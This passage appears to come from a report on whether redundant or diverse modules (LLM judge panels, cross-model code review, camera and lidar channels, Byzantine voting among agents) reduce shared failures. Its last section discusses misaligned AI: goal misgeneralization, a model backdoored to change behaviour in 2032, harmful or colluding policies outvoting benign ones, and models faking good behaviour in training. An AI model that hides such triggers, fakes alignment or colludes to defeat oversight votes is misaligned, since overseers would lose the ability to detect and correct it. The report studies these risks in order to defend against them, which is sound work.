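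### Panels of judges

Developers sometimes replace a single judge with a panel and take a majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main task, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from the one chosen by a majority of 100 people.

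The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of models that Choi and colleagues applied to medical images, nine such judges are worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. However many judges with the same correlation join the panel, its worth can't rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The results were similar on other tasks.

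| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between sentences, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

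Even unanimity was weaker evidence than it seems. On the first set, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1 percent) were wrong. Independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but did not all give the same answer, which brings the all-wrong rate to 5.1 percent (51 items).

Using judges from different families hardly helped here either. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges made almost no difference.

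Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. The panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. The chatbot task also has fixed answers. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three other tasks.

A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) found this with 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping, which were worth only 2.6 votes by Kohli's formula. Model family mattered more in this case, with an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

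Models from different companies can also be confidently wrong in the same way. Ding, whose work on repeated answers was discussed earlier, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate science questions. In the table below, "Expected" is the rate at which two models' wrong answers would match if each kept its own preferences among the options but their choices were otherwise unrelated.

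| Claude model | Both it and GPT-4.1 wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 questions | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 questions | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 questions | 6 (50%) | 27% |

On the questions both got wrong, each model usually repeated its answer in most of its runs, so rerunning it would have given little warning of the error. The sample is very small, and the result for Opus could be chance. Some answer keys may also be wrong. All four models missed six questions, including one where they all chose D and the key lists B.

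### What disagreement can reveal

When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is much better evidence than agreement. In a software migration project described in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), the researchers tried a second model to save money. It disagreed with the first on one unit of the work, which led them to a wrong translation that their process had already accepted.

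A second model can also provide a warning without writing an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second read the answer. They then calculated how improbable the second model found the words. If the answer has $T$ fragments of text and the second model gives fragment $t$ a probability of $p_t$, the score is

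$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

The score is 1 if the second model was certain of every fragment, and rises as the answer becomes more surprising to it. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered confidently that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability, which marked the answer as a likely error. (The right year is 1941.)

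Gorbett and Jana measured how often a score meant to flag errors ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the second model's surprise at the first model's answer averaged 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. On school mathematics, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58, but comparing the first model's answer with one the second model worked out independently achieved about 0.90. That comparison required more computation.

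The warning fails when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, surprise scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. In their study of true and false claims, Gorbett and colleagues found that disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate probe's errors. A developer who sends every disagreement to a person will catch some mistakes, but can't treat the remaining answers as safe.

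### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Solving a Sudoku puzzle can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Checking a fact such as a drug dose, though, requires the same knowledge as stating it.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine kinds of task. They measured the benefit of a checker by its verifier gain:

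$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}.$$

A checker's gain is the improvement in accuracy if the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the lenient checker has a gain of 1.8 percentage points and the strict one 7.6.

Gains from checking were largest on mathematics, logic and Sudoku, and smaller on tasks that depend on knowledge. They were also larger when the solver and checker came from different model families than when a model checked its own work. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the solver's.

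Gorbett and colleagues found only a small benefit from mixing families, perhaps because they had two models judge claims that neither had written, while Lu and colleagues had checkers read other models' solutions. A checker may find a faulty solution convincing if it would have reasoned the same way, which would make a checker from a different family more useful. Self-checking also did little for the strongest models, partly because they often checked their work while solving the problem, which left less for a second check to find.

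Having language models review computer programs has brought both large benefits and real harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 draft programs for 116 contest problems. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and returned it either unchanged or revised.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
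|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude fixed 26 of the 33 programs that GPT-5.5 had got wrong, so one model can correct many of another's mistakes. But GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of them when it reviewed its own work, so much of the benefit came from a second look rather than from a different model. The reviewers could also rewrite the programs, so they were partly solving the problems themselves. Claude alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost.

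A smaller experiment also leaves it unclear whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is better at finding errors. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. However, the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer.

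Training a model to find faults can also help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes 2024 work in which trained critics caught more bugs in model-written code than people working alone did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did by itself.

The result closest to corner cases is less encouraging. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested whether a reviewer could stop coding agents from building on a false assumption. Ten recent models each reviewed 1,090 pairs of programs, one wrong and one correct, written by the same author for the same request. Seven models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Each model judged both programs in a pair correctly only 4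 to 19 percent of the time. The reviewers had only the information the experiment gave them, and one that could run the program or look up the missing fact might do much better.

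## Which differences between modules reduce shared failures?

Developers can make modules differ in many ways, and each removes some shared causes of failure and leaves others.

| Difference | Shared cause it can remove | What the modules still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed (the starting values for training) | Chance results of one training run | Design, training data, wrong labels and shortcuts |
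| Prompt | Sensitivity to one wording of the instructions | Everything the model learned, right or wrong |
| Programming language | Slips that one language invites; faults in one compiler | The specification and often the algorithm |
| Architecture | Weaknesses of one network design | Training data and the shortcuts in them |
| Training data | Gaps, wrong labels and shortcuts in one collection | The definition of the task |
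| Developer | One team's habits and misunderstandings | The requirements, and often data, tools or a pretrained base |
| Sensor | Objects that one sensor can't detect | The software that interprets the scene |
| Method or physical principle | Errors in one way of recognising a danger | The requirements, and situations that are hard by any method |

In the experiments described earlier, changing the random seed or prompt had little effect on shared failures, changing the programming language reduced them slightly, and changing the training data reduced them much more.

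Littlewood and Strigini (2000) compared such choices for Britain's nuclear industry in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*. They had too little data to rank the choices, but they argue that a difference introduced early in development usually carries through to later stages. Two teams that use different algorithms also write different code, so the compiler and processor also do different work. A difference introduced late doesn't change the earlier stages, so programs in two languages can contain the same wrong algorithm.

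Even quite different programs can fail together if they run on the same type of processor and operating system. If an emergency produces a burst of signals, both programs load their systems heavily at the same moment, and a flaw in the processor or operating system that appears only under overload can stop both. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend different processors wherever processor faults are a concern, however different the programs are.

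### The same program on altered inputs

Writing a second program is expensive, so Paul Ammann and John Knight studied whether a program could serve as its own backup. In their method, called data diversity, the same program runs on a slightly altered input with the same meaning. Some failures occur only within a narrow range of input values, so a small change may move the input out of that range.

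Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, includes their pilot study, which used faults from the 1986 missile programs. It tested an arrangement that they named a retry block:

1. Run the program on the original input.
2. Apply an acceptance test to the output.
3. If the output fails the test, alter the input slightly and run the program again.
4. Repeat until an output passes or no retries remain.

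Let $p$ be the program's failure rate, and let $Q$ be the probability that an altered input causes a failure, given that the original did. If the acceptance test never makes a mistake, a system with $n$ retries fails at a rate of

$$p \times E[Q^n].$$

$Q$ varies from one failing input to another, because an input near the edge of the failing range is easier to move out of it than one deep inside. Retries therefore don't fail independently, for much the same reason that separately written programs don't.

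The researchers altered an input by moving each radar point a fixed distance in a random direction. For one fault and a distance of 0.01, on coordinates running from −40 to 40, 59 percent of the failures remained after one retry. If retries were independent, 35 percent would have remained after a second, but 43 percent did.

The benefit varied enormously between the seven faults.

| Fault | Failures left after two retries, distance 0.001 | Distance 0.01 | Distance 0.1 |
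|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the faults | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fault 7.1 | 87% | 43% | 11% |
| Fault 9.1 | 97% | 83% | 19% |
| Fault 6.2 | 100% | 96% | 81% |

Larger changes to the input worked better, but they are also more likely to alter the correct answer. The method suits control systems with imprecise sensors, because a change smaller than the measurement error shouldn't matter.

Data diversity does little against a mistake that covers a wide range of inputs. In the earlier circle example, the third point would have to move about three-quarters of a unit away from the midpoint of the other two before the faulty program gave the right answer. Rewording the request is a language model's equivalent of altering the input. That may help if the failure depends on the wording, but it won't help a model that ignores the contract's definition of a month.

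A retry block also needs a good acceptance test, a kind of checker. Alternatively, a system can run several copies at once, each on a differently altered input, and vote on their outputs.

Copies can also run under different conditions by accident. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The pair tolerated 82 percent of the failures caused by software, because many of them depended on a momentary state of one machine. Those were mostly random failures in this report's terms, so the figure provides little evidence about input-bound ones.

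### Two models and two images

A car with two cameras can give two models different images of the same scene. Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, calculated how much this helps. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the models' failure rates, with $f_1$ no larger than $f_2$. The calculation uses two more quantities:

- $\alpha$ is the share of model 1's failing images on which model 2 also fails.
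- $\beta$ is the probability that model 1 fails on the second image, given that it failed on the first.

If both models receive the same image, they fail together at a rate of $\alpha f_1$. If model 1 processes both images, it fails on both at a rate of $\beta f_1$. With two models and two images, the rate is

$$f_1\left[\alpha\beta + (1-\beta)\,\frac{f_2-\alpha f_1}{1-f_1}\right].$$

The first term in the bracket covers second images that model 1 would also fail on, and the other covers those that model 1 could handle but model 2 can't.

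Suppose that each model fails on 20 percent of images, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4. Two models with one image fail together 10 percent of the time, and one model with two images fails on both 8 percent of the time. For two models with two images, the rate is

$$0.2\left[0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times \frac{0.2 - 0.1}{0.8}\right] = 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percent, compared with 4 percent if the failures were independent. (Machida also prints a shorter formula, which gives 6 percent, but it doesn't follow from this one.)

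When failures are rare, the second term is negligible and the rate is close to $\alpha\beta f_1$. If each model fails on one image in 1,000, two models given the same image fail together once in 2,000 images. Giving them different images reduces this to about once in 5,000.

The real benefit is probably smaller. The formula assumes that, among images model 1 can handle, a second image of the same scene is no harder for model 2 than any other. But in fog, a better angle may be enough for model 1 and not for model 2.

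In a small test described in *N-version Machine Learning System*, Machida's Laboratory for System Dependability used altered copies of images instead of a second camera. One network received a noisy copy and a rotated copy of each of 980 images of the digit zero. It misread both copies of only one image, but it had misread only three of the unaltered images, so there was little room for improvement.

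### Camera and lidar

Using different sensors can remove a cause of failure that remains when modules differ only in their models. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it works in the dark and can often detect an obstacle when low sun blinds a camera. A camera can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, which a lidar can't.

A second sensor doesn't help when the car's software detects an object but misinterprets it. Waymo's cars carry lidar as well as cameras, and in the Phoenix collisions the software had detected the pickup but mispredicted its path. On the flooded road in 2026, the car detected the water and kept going. Even separate software for each sensor could have mispredicted the pickup's path if both developers had assumed that vehicles move in the direction they point.

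TIGARS, a research project on the safety of autonomous vehicles, studied these issues using a modified golf cart with a stereo camera and a lidar. The project's guidance, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), recommends putting sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels. It also advises developers not to assume that the channels fail independently, and to use experimental data on the correlation between their failures where possible.

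Their own tests support the warning. The lidar was there partly to cover the camera's blind spot, but in the laboratory it sometimes missed obstacles there or measured their distance poorly. A fully virtual simulation had not revealed this shared weakness. In other laboratory tests, the recognition software often mistook a panel with a picture of a car for a bed. A lidar could have measured the distance to the panel, but it couldn't have corrected that mistake.

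Retraining can also remove protection that a pair of channels once had. The TIGARS team retrained a neural network that classified computer-network sessions as clean or as attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. These made up almost half of its roughly 1,700 errors after retraining. If retraining improved a car's camera network overall but introduced errors where the lidar is weak, the car could become less safe. The team didn't observe this in a vehicle, but the possibility is a good reason to retest the channels together after each retraining.

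### A simple module that may be perfect

Shared failures are hard to measure in very reliable modules because they seldom occur during tests. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid part of this problem by pairing a complex module with one so simple that it may have no faults. They modeled this pairing on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, while the backup is much simpler and hard-wired.

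Let $p_A$ be the complex module's failure rate, and let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple module is imperfect, meaning it would fail on at least one input.

1. The pair fails only if module A fails and module B is imperfect, because a perfect module B handles every input.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect module B, which is that it fails every time module A does.
3. Whether module B is perfect doesn't change from one input to the next. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, a failure by module A on a particular input tells nothing about whether module B is perfect.
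4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary modules is usually wrong because some inputs are hard for both. Multiplying is valid here because step 2 already allows for those inputs by assuming that module B, if imperfect, fails whenever module A does.

If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are each one in 1,000, the pair fails at most once in a million inputs on average. This average covers two possibilities. There is a 99.9 percent chance that module B is perfect and the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, the pair may fail as often as module A alone.

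The argument assumes that either module can put the system into a safe state and that both have the right requirements. A mistake in the requirements could defeat both modules, so Littlewood and Rushby add a probability $C$ that such a common fault exists. They make the pessimistic assumption that it would cause the system to fail every time:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

They consider one in 100,000 a reasonable value for $C$. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ still at one in 1,000, the limit is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 91,000. The common fault accounts for more than 90 percent of this limit, so making both $p_A$ and $p_B$ ten times smaller would lower it by only 9 percent.

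A value for $p_B$ is also difficult to justify, because passing every test doesn't prove that a module is perfect. To estimate $p_B$ from experience, developers would need a record of similar modules. By the rule of three, they would need 3,000 such modules, all known to be perfect, to show that $p_B$ is below one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Rushby rely instead on expert judgement, supported by formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They think one in 1,000 is plausible for a small, thoroughly verified module. Most of that allowance is for errors in the formal specification and differences between the verified program and the one that runs, and a tenth is for faults in the proof software.

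Such proofs have traditionally taken a lot of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which should make verification less work and let developers verify more modules, including larger ones. But the specification can still be wrong, because a proof only shows that the program meets its specification.

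A monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 met its specification and still caused danger. In May 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, stalled several times and rolled violently. Its monitoring system treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The system reset itself, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

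In a self-driving car, module A could be a large neural network and module B a few lines of verified code that stop the car if the lidar detects anything within braking distance. This works for dangers that are simple to describe. It is hard to see how a similar rule could identify a police officer directing traffic.

### Voting or stopping when either module objects

The rule for combining modules affects both how many dangers the system misses and how often it stops needlessly. Suppose each module misses 1,000 of every 100,000 dangers and stops needlessly in 100 of every 100,000 safe situations. The table compares independent failures with a case in which one-fifth of each kind of failure affects every module at once. All figures are per 100,000.

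| Rule | Missed dangers, independent | False stops, independent | Missed dangers, one-fifth shared | False stops, one-fifth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Two modules, either can stop | 10 | 200 | 206 | 180 |
| Two modules, both must agree to stop | 1,990 | 0.1 | 1,794 | 20 |
| Three modules, two must agree to stop | 30 | 0.3 | 219 | 20 |
| Three modules, any can stop | 0.1 | 300 | 200 | 260 |

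If failures are independent, a machine that stops when either of two modules signals danger misses a third as many dangers as one that stops on a vote of three modules. If the modules share failures, every rule misses at least 200 dangers. The three-module vote then misses only slightly more than the two-module rule and causes a ninth as many false stops, so it may be worth the cost of a third module.

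This comparison assumes that the three modules are equally different. Suppose instead that two use similar cameras and the third uses a lidar. If glare hides 500 dangers from both cameras and the lidar detects them all, a majority vote misses all 500 because the cameras outvote the lidar, while a rule that lets the lidar stop the car by itself misses none.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) gives an example of the same difficulty. Four of a car's five modules identify an object as a harmless plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so the car follows the majority and drives on. In the paper's example the four are right, and the vote prevents a needless stop. But if the object were a person whom only the fifth module recognised, the same vote would cause a collision.

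One compromise is to match the response to how many modules object. Suppose an objection from a single module is a false alarm 500 times for every time it is right. Emergency braking at every objection would itself be dangerous, but slowing down unnecessarily 500 times to avoid hitting one person could well be worthwhile.

The TIGARS golf cart had no such compromise and came to a complete stop after a single braking signal. Errors in measuring distance sometimes triggered this signal when the object ahead was far enough away that braking was unnecessary. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested braking only after several consecutive signals, which would filter out brief errors but delay the response. With ten readings a second, waiting for a third signal takes an extra 0.2 seconds, during which a cart moving at 20 kilometres per hour travels about one metre.

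Requiring agreement can also suppress a correct warning. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a backup system should have warned the crew, but the display showed its warning only if both fuel-control computers had failed. They suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

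### When a more different module makes things worse

A module that differs more from the others may also be less reliable, so whether it is worth adding depends on how the system uses it.

A weak module can be a good backup if either module can stop the machine. If it misses 40 percent of dangers, but its misses are unrelated to the main module's, it still catches 60 percent of the dangers that the main module misses. By comparison, a second ResNet-50 in the ImageNet experiment corrected only about 17 percent of the first one's errors. Adding the weak module can't increase the number of missed dangers, though it may cause too many false stops.

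Weak modules can cancel the benefit of a majority vote, even when they fail on different inputs from the strongest module. Suppose module A fails once in 1,000 inputs, and modules B and C each fail once in 100. If C also fails on one in ten of B's failures, B and C fail together once in 1,000 inputs. They outvote A on those inputs even if A is right on all of them, so the vote is no more reliable than A alone.

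Littlewood and Strigini advise developers to distinguish weaknesses that come with a useful strength from those that don't. For example, the programming language C checks data types less strictly than Pascal does. Adding stricter checks to the C version of a program makes it more like the Pascal version, but is normally worth doing because it prevents errors. The decision is harder if strict checks make some routines much more difficult to write. The C version might then be reliable exactly where the Pascal version is weak, and the added checks could remove that advantage.

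They also describe an experiment in which programmers had to write a control program in Prolog, a language based on logical rules, but ended up using it to imitate an ordinary step-by-step language. This probably made the program less reliable without making it usefully different. A developer who picks an inferior language model only because another company made it takes a similar risk.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

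Some researchers want to combine AI modules using Byzantine fault tolerance, methods that let a group of computers agree even if some of them behave arbitrarily or maliciously, for instance by sending different answers to different members. To tolerate $f$ faulty modules, the group needs at least $3f + 1$ modules, and at least $2f + 1$ of them must agree on a decision.

A group of four modules can tolerate one faulty module, and three must agree on each decision. Any two sets of three share at least two modules, and at least one of those works correctly. A correct module won't approve two conflicting decisions, so the group can't either.

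DeVadoss and Artzt propose this arrangement for AI systems, with modules that differ in design, training data and supplier. They argue that these differences make the modules less likely to share a flaw that appears in a corner case. That is reasonable if the alternative is identical copies. But the guarantee holds only while no more than $f$ modules are faulty, and a shared flaw can make more than $f$ modules faulty at once. DeVadoss and Artzt acknowledge this and point to the Space Shuttle, where four computers ran the same software and a fifth ran a separately written program as a backup.

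In the earlier example with a few hard inputs, a single module fails about once in 2,500 inputs. In a group of four such modules, two or more fail together about once in 2,900 inputs. Since the group can tolerate only one faulty module, it exceeds its limit almost as often as a single module fails.

When modules fail together, usually only two of the four are wrong, so no answer gets the three votes required, and a machine that can stop safely may do so. At least three are wrong about once in 12,000 inputs, and if three of the wrong answers match, the group accepts that answer.

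*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that language models make mistakes but don't act maliciously, and uses only $2f + 1$ agents with a majority vote. That many agents is enough if a reliable program counts the votes, because $f + 1$ right answers outnumber $f$ wrong ones. The method still requires that at most $f$ agents are wrong at the same time.

Language models may also be bad at carrying out the agreement procedure themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a starting number and asked the group to settle on any one of them. With no malicious agents, 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 percent. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Just warning the larger model that malicious agents might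 be present lowered its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

Most failed runs ended without a decision rather than with an invalid one. Both models were small, so stronger ones might do much better, but an ordinary program could do this task without error. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, likewise found that agents failed to agree in settings where a conventional algorithm would succeed. Adding filters from conventional algorithms improved agreement.

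Other proposals limit what a dishonest agent can do. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent judges how much to trust the answers it receives, so a dishonest sender can't gain trust just by claiming to be certain. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) has several agents score every answer and combines the scores with a geometric median, a kind of average that a few extreme scores can't move far. This method works only if most of the scoring agents are honest, and even honest agents can give the same wrong answer a high score.

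## Does redundancy help when the flaw lies in what an AI system is trying to do?

In most of the failures described so far, a system misjudges a scene, a calculation or a fact. A system can also competently pursue the wrong goal. Redundancy is harder to use against this flaw, because copies of a model share its goal, and a more capable module may pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

### Skilled behaviour, wrong goal

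A system's aim, in this sense, is the outcome that its behaviour reliably works towards. The word implies nothing about awareness or feelings.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an AI agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it tended to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same rewards during training, so the agent's training results could not show which goal it had learned. This resembles the shortcuts that image classifiers learn, except that the agent kept its skills and only its goal was wrong.

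*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) attributes a failure to a wrong goal only if the model was capable of achieving the intended one, and otherwise classes it as a capability failure. By that test, the Phoenix robotaxis probably had a capability failure, because their software could not predict where the pickup truck would go.

The usual remedies for an AI system's mistakes can backfire when its goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system that predicts the results of its actions more accurately will make fewer mistakes, but will also plan better towards a wrong goal if it has one.

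A wrong aim can stay hidden until a rare situation arises. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who never change the date will not find the flaw. When 2032 arrives, every input will contain the trigger, and every copy of the model will change its behaviour at once. A vote among three copies would not expose the failure, because all three would respond to the trigger in the same way.

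### Reliability amplification

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how to build a trustworthy system from policies that are probably trustworthy. A policy is a rule for how a system responds to each input, and Christiano calls it benign only if it behaves benignly on every input. Suppose a policy drawn at random from some source is benign with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and actively harmful with probability $\varepsilon$. Reliability amplification means combining several such policies into a system that is much less likely to be harmful.

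Christiano needed this because another part of the plan builds a strong agent out of many weak ones, and one bad agent can spoil the result. If a task uses ten agents that are each harmful with probability 1 percent, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one is harmful.

The proposed method has four steps:

1. Draw three policies at random.
2. Let them discuss the decision, and have each propose an action.
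3. Have each policy vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If the draws are independent and two benign policies always outvote a harmful one, the system fails only when at least two of the three are harmful. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, this happens 0.03 percent of the time, by the earlier formula for a majority vote of three. A vote among three such groups would fail about once in 3.8 million times.

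This works only if the benign policies can recognise a bad proposal. In 2.9 percent of cases, exactly one of the three policies proposes something harmful. If the benign policies couldn't tell good proposals from bad and the group chose at random, the system would be harmful 1 percent of the time, the same as a single policy. If the harmful proposal won in one in ten of those cases, the rate would be about 0.3 percent.

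The calculation also depends on where the 1 percent comes from. Suppose each training run has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful policy. Three copies from one run are all benign or all harmful, so the vote fails 1 percent of the time. Policies from three separate runs should do better, but a shared factor such as training data might still give them all the same harmful aim. In every row below, each policy taken alone is harmful with probability 1 percent.

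| Chance that a shared cause makes all three harmful | Vote fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 1% | 1% |

It is hard to know which row applies to real models, because an aim that is visible only in rare situations is hard to count.

Christiano also listed ways the problem is harder than ordinary redundant computing, where every working computer gives the same answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each policy picks one at random. Unless the policies with good answers can agree on one, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1 percent. Long plans are harder still, because once the group adopts one policy's opening move, the others must understand the plan behind it to take over if that policy later fails. A harmful policy that is much more capable than the others may also propose something whose danger they can't detect.

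*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) offers a way round the lack of a single right answer. The method asks how probable each model finds a given answer, so the models don't have to write the same text. It draws an answer from one of $k$ models at random and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}},$$

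where $s$ is the number of models that the developer assumes are safe. If the method rejects the answer, it tries again, and after a fixed number of attempts it declines to answer.

Suppose that one of three models assigns a 30 percent probability to a harmful answer, the other two assign it 0.1 percent, and $s$ is 2. A randomly chosen model writes the harmful answer about 10 percent of the time, and the method accepts it in about 1 percent of those cases. Each attempt therefore has a 0.1 percent chance of releasing the harmful answer, the same as for the two safer models. Allowing up to ten attempts could raise this chance to about 1 percent. The system may also often decline to answer if the safe models' good answers rarely overlap.

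*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the approach to models that collude or behave arbitrarily, as long as they are a minority. Neither method protects against a harmful aim that most of the models share, because those models would all give the harmful answer a high probability.

### Security amplification

Reliability amplification treats each policy as wholly benign or wholly harmful. But a policy may behave well on nearly all inputs and badly on a few. Christiano treats fixing this as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. He measures success mainly by how hard bad inputs are to find, and less by their share of all inputs, because an attacker, or a system searching hard for approval, can seek them out.

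Voting increases the failure rate on inputs where each member usually fails, a problem that readers of the proposal raised and that also appears in Eckhardt and Lee's model. For example, two policies might each fail on 1 percent of runs overall. The first has a 1 percent chance of failing on any input, while the second fails 90 percent of the time on one input in 90 and never on the rest. A majority vote of three independent runs lowers the first policy's failure rate to 0.03 percent but raises the second's to 1.08 percent, because the majority is wrong 97 percent of the time on the bad inputs.

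Christiano's remedy was to divide the input so that no copy of the agent sees all of it. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. A separate copy could read each word and answer questions about it, and other copies could work out the meaning of the sentence from those answers. To cause a failure, an attacker would have to get the system to reassemble the phrase internally, which should be harder than sending it.

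Christiano later wrote that this method can't work by itself. It was also meant to remove only weaknesses that a system inherits from human judgement, not those that arise in training. An aim like running to the end of the level arises in training, so even a successful version of the method might not have removed it.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

If voting among similar models gives limited protection, developers can instead combine different safety techniques. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to this idea, which they call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions.

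They chose seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.
- AI feedback replaces the human raters with a model that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's judgements to train a stronger model.
- Debate has two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alters it.
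- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined work. (This is the plan for which Christiano needed reliability amplification.)
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world.

Dung and Mai reasoned about whether each technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions. The table lists their verdicts.

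| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
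| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
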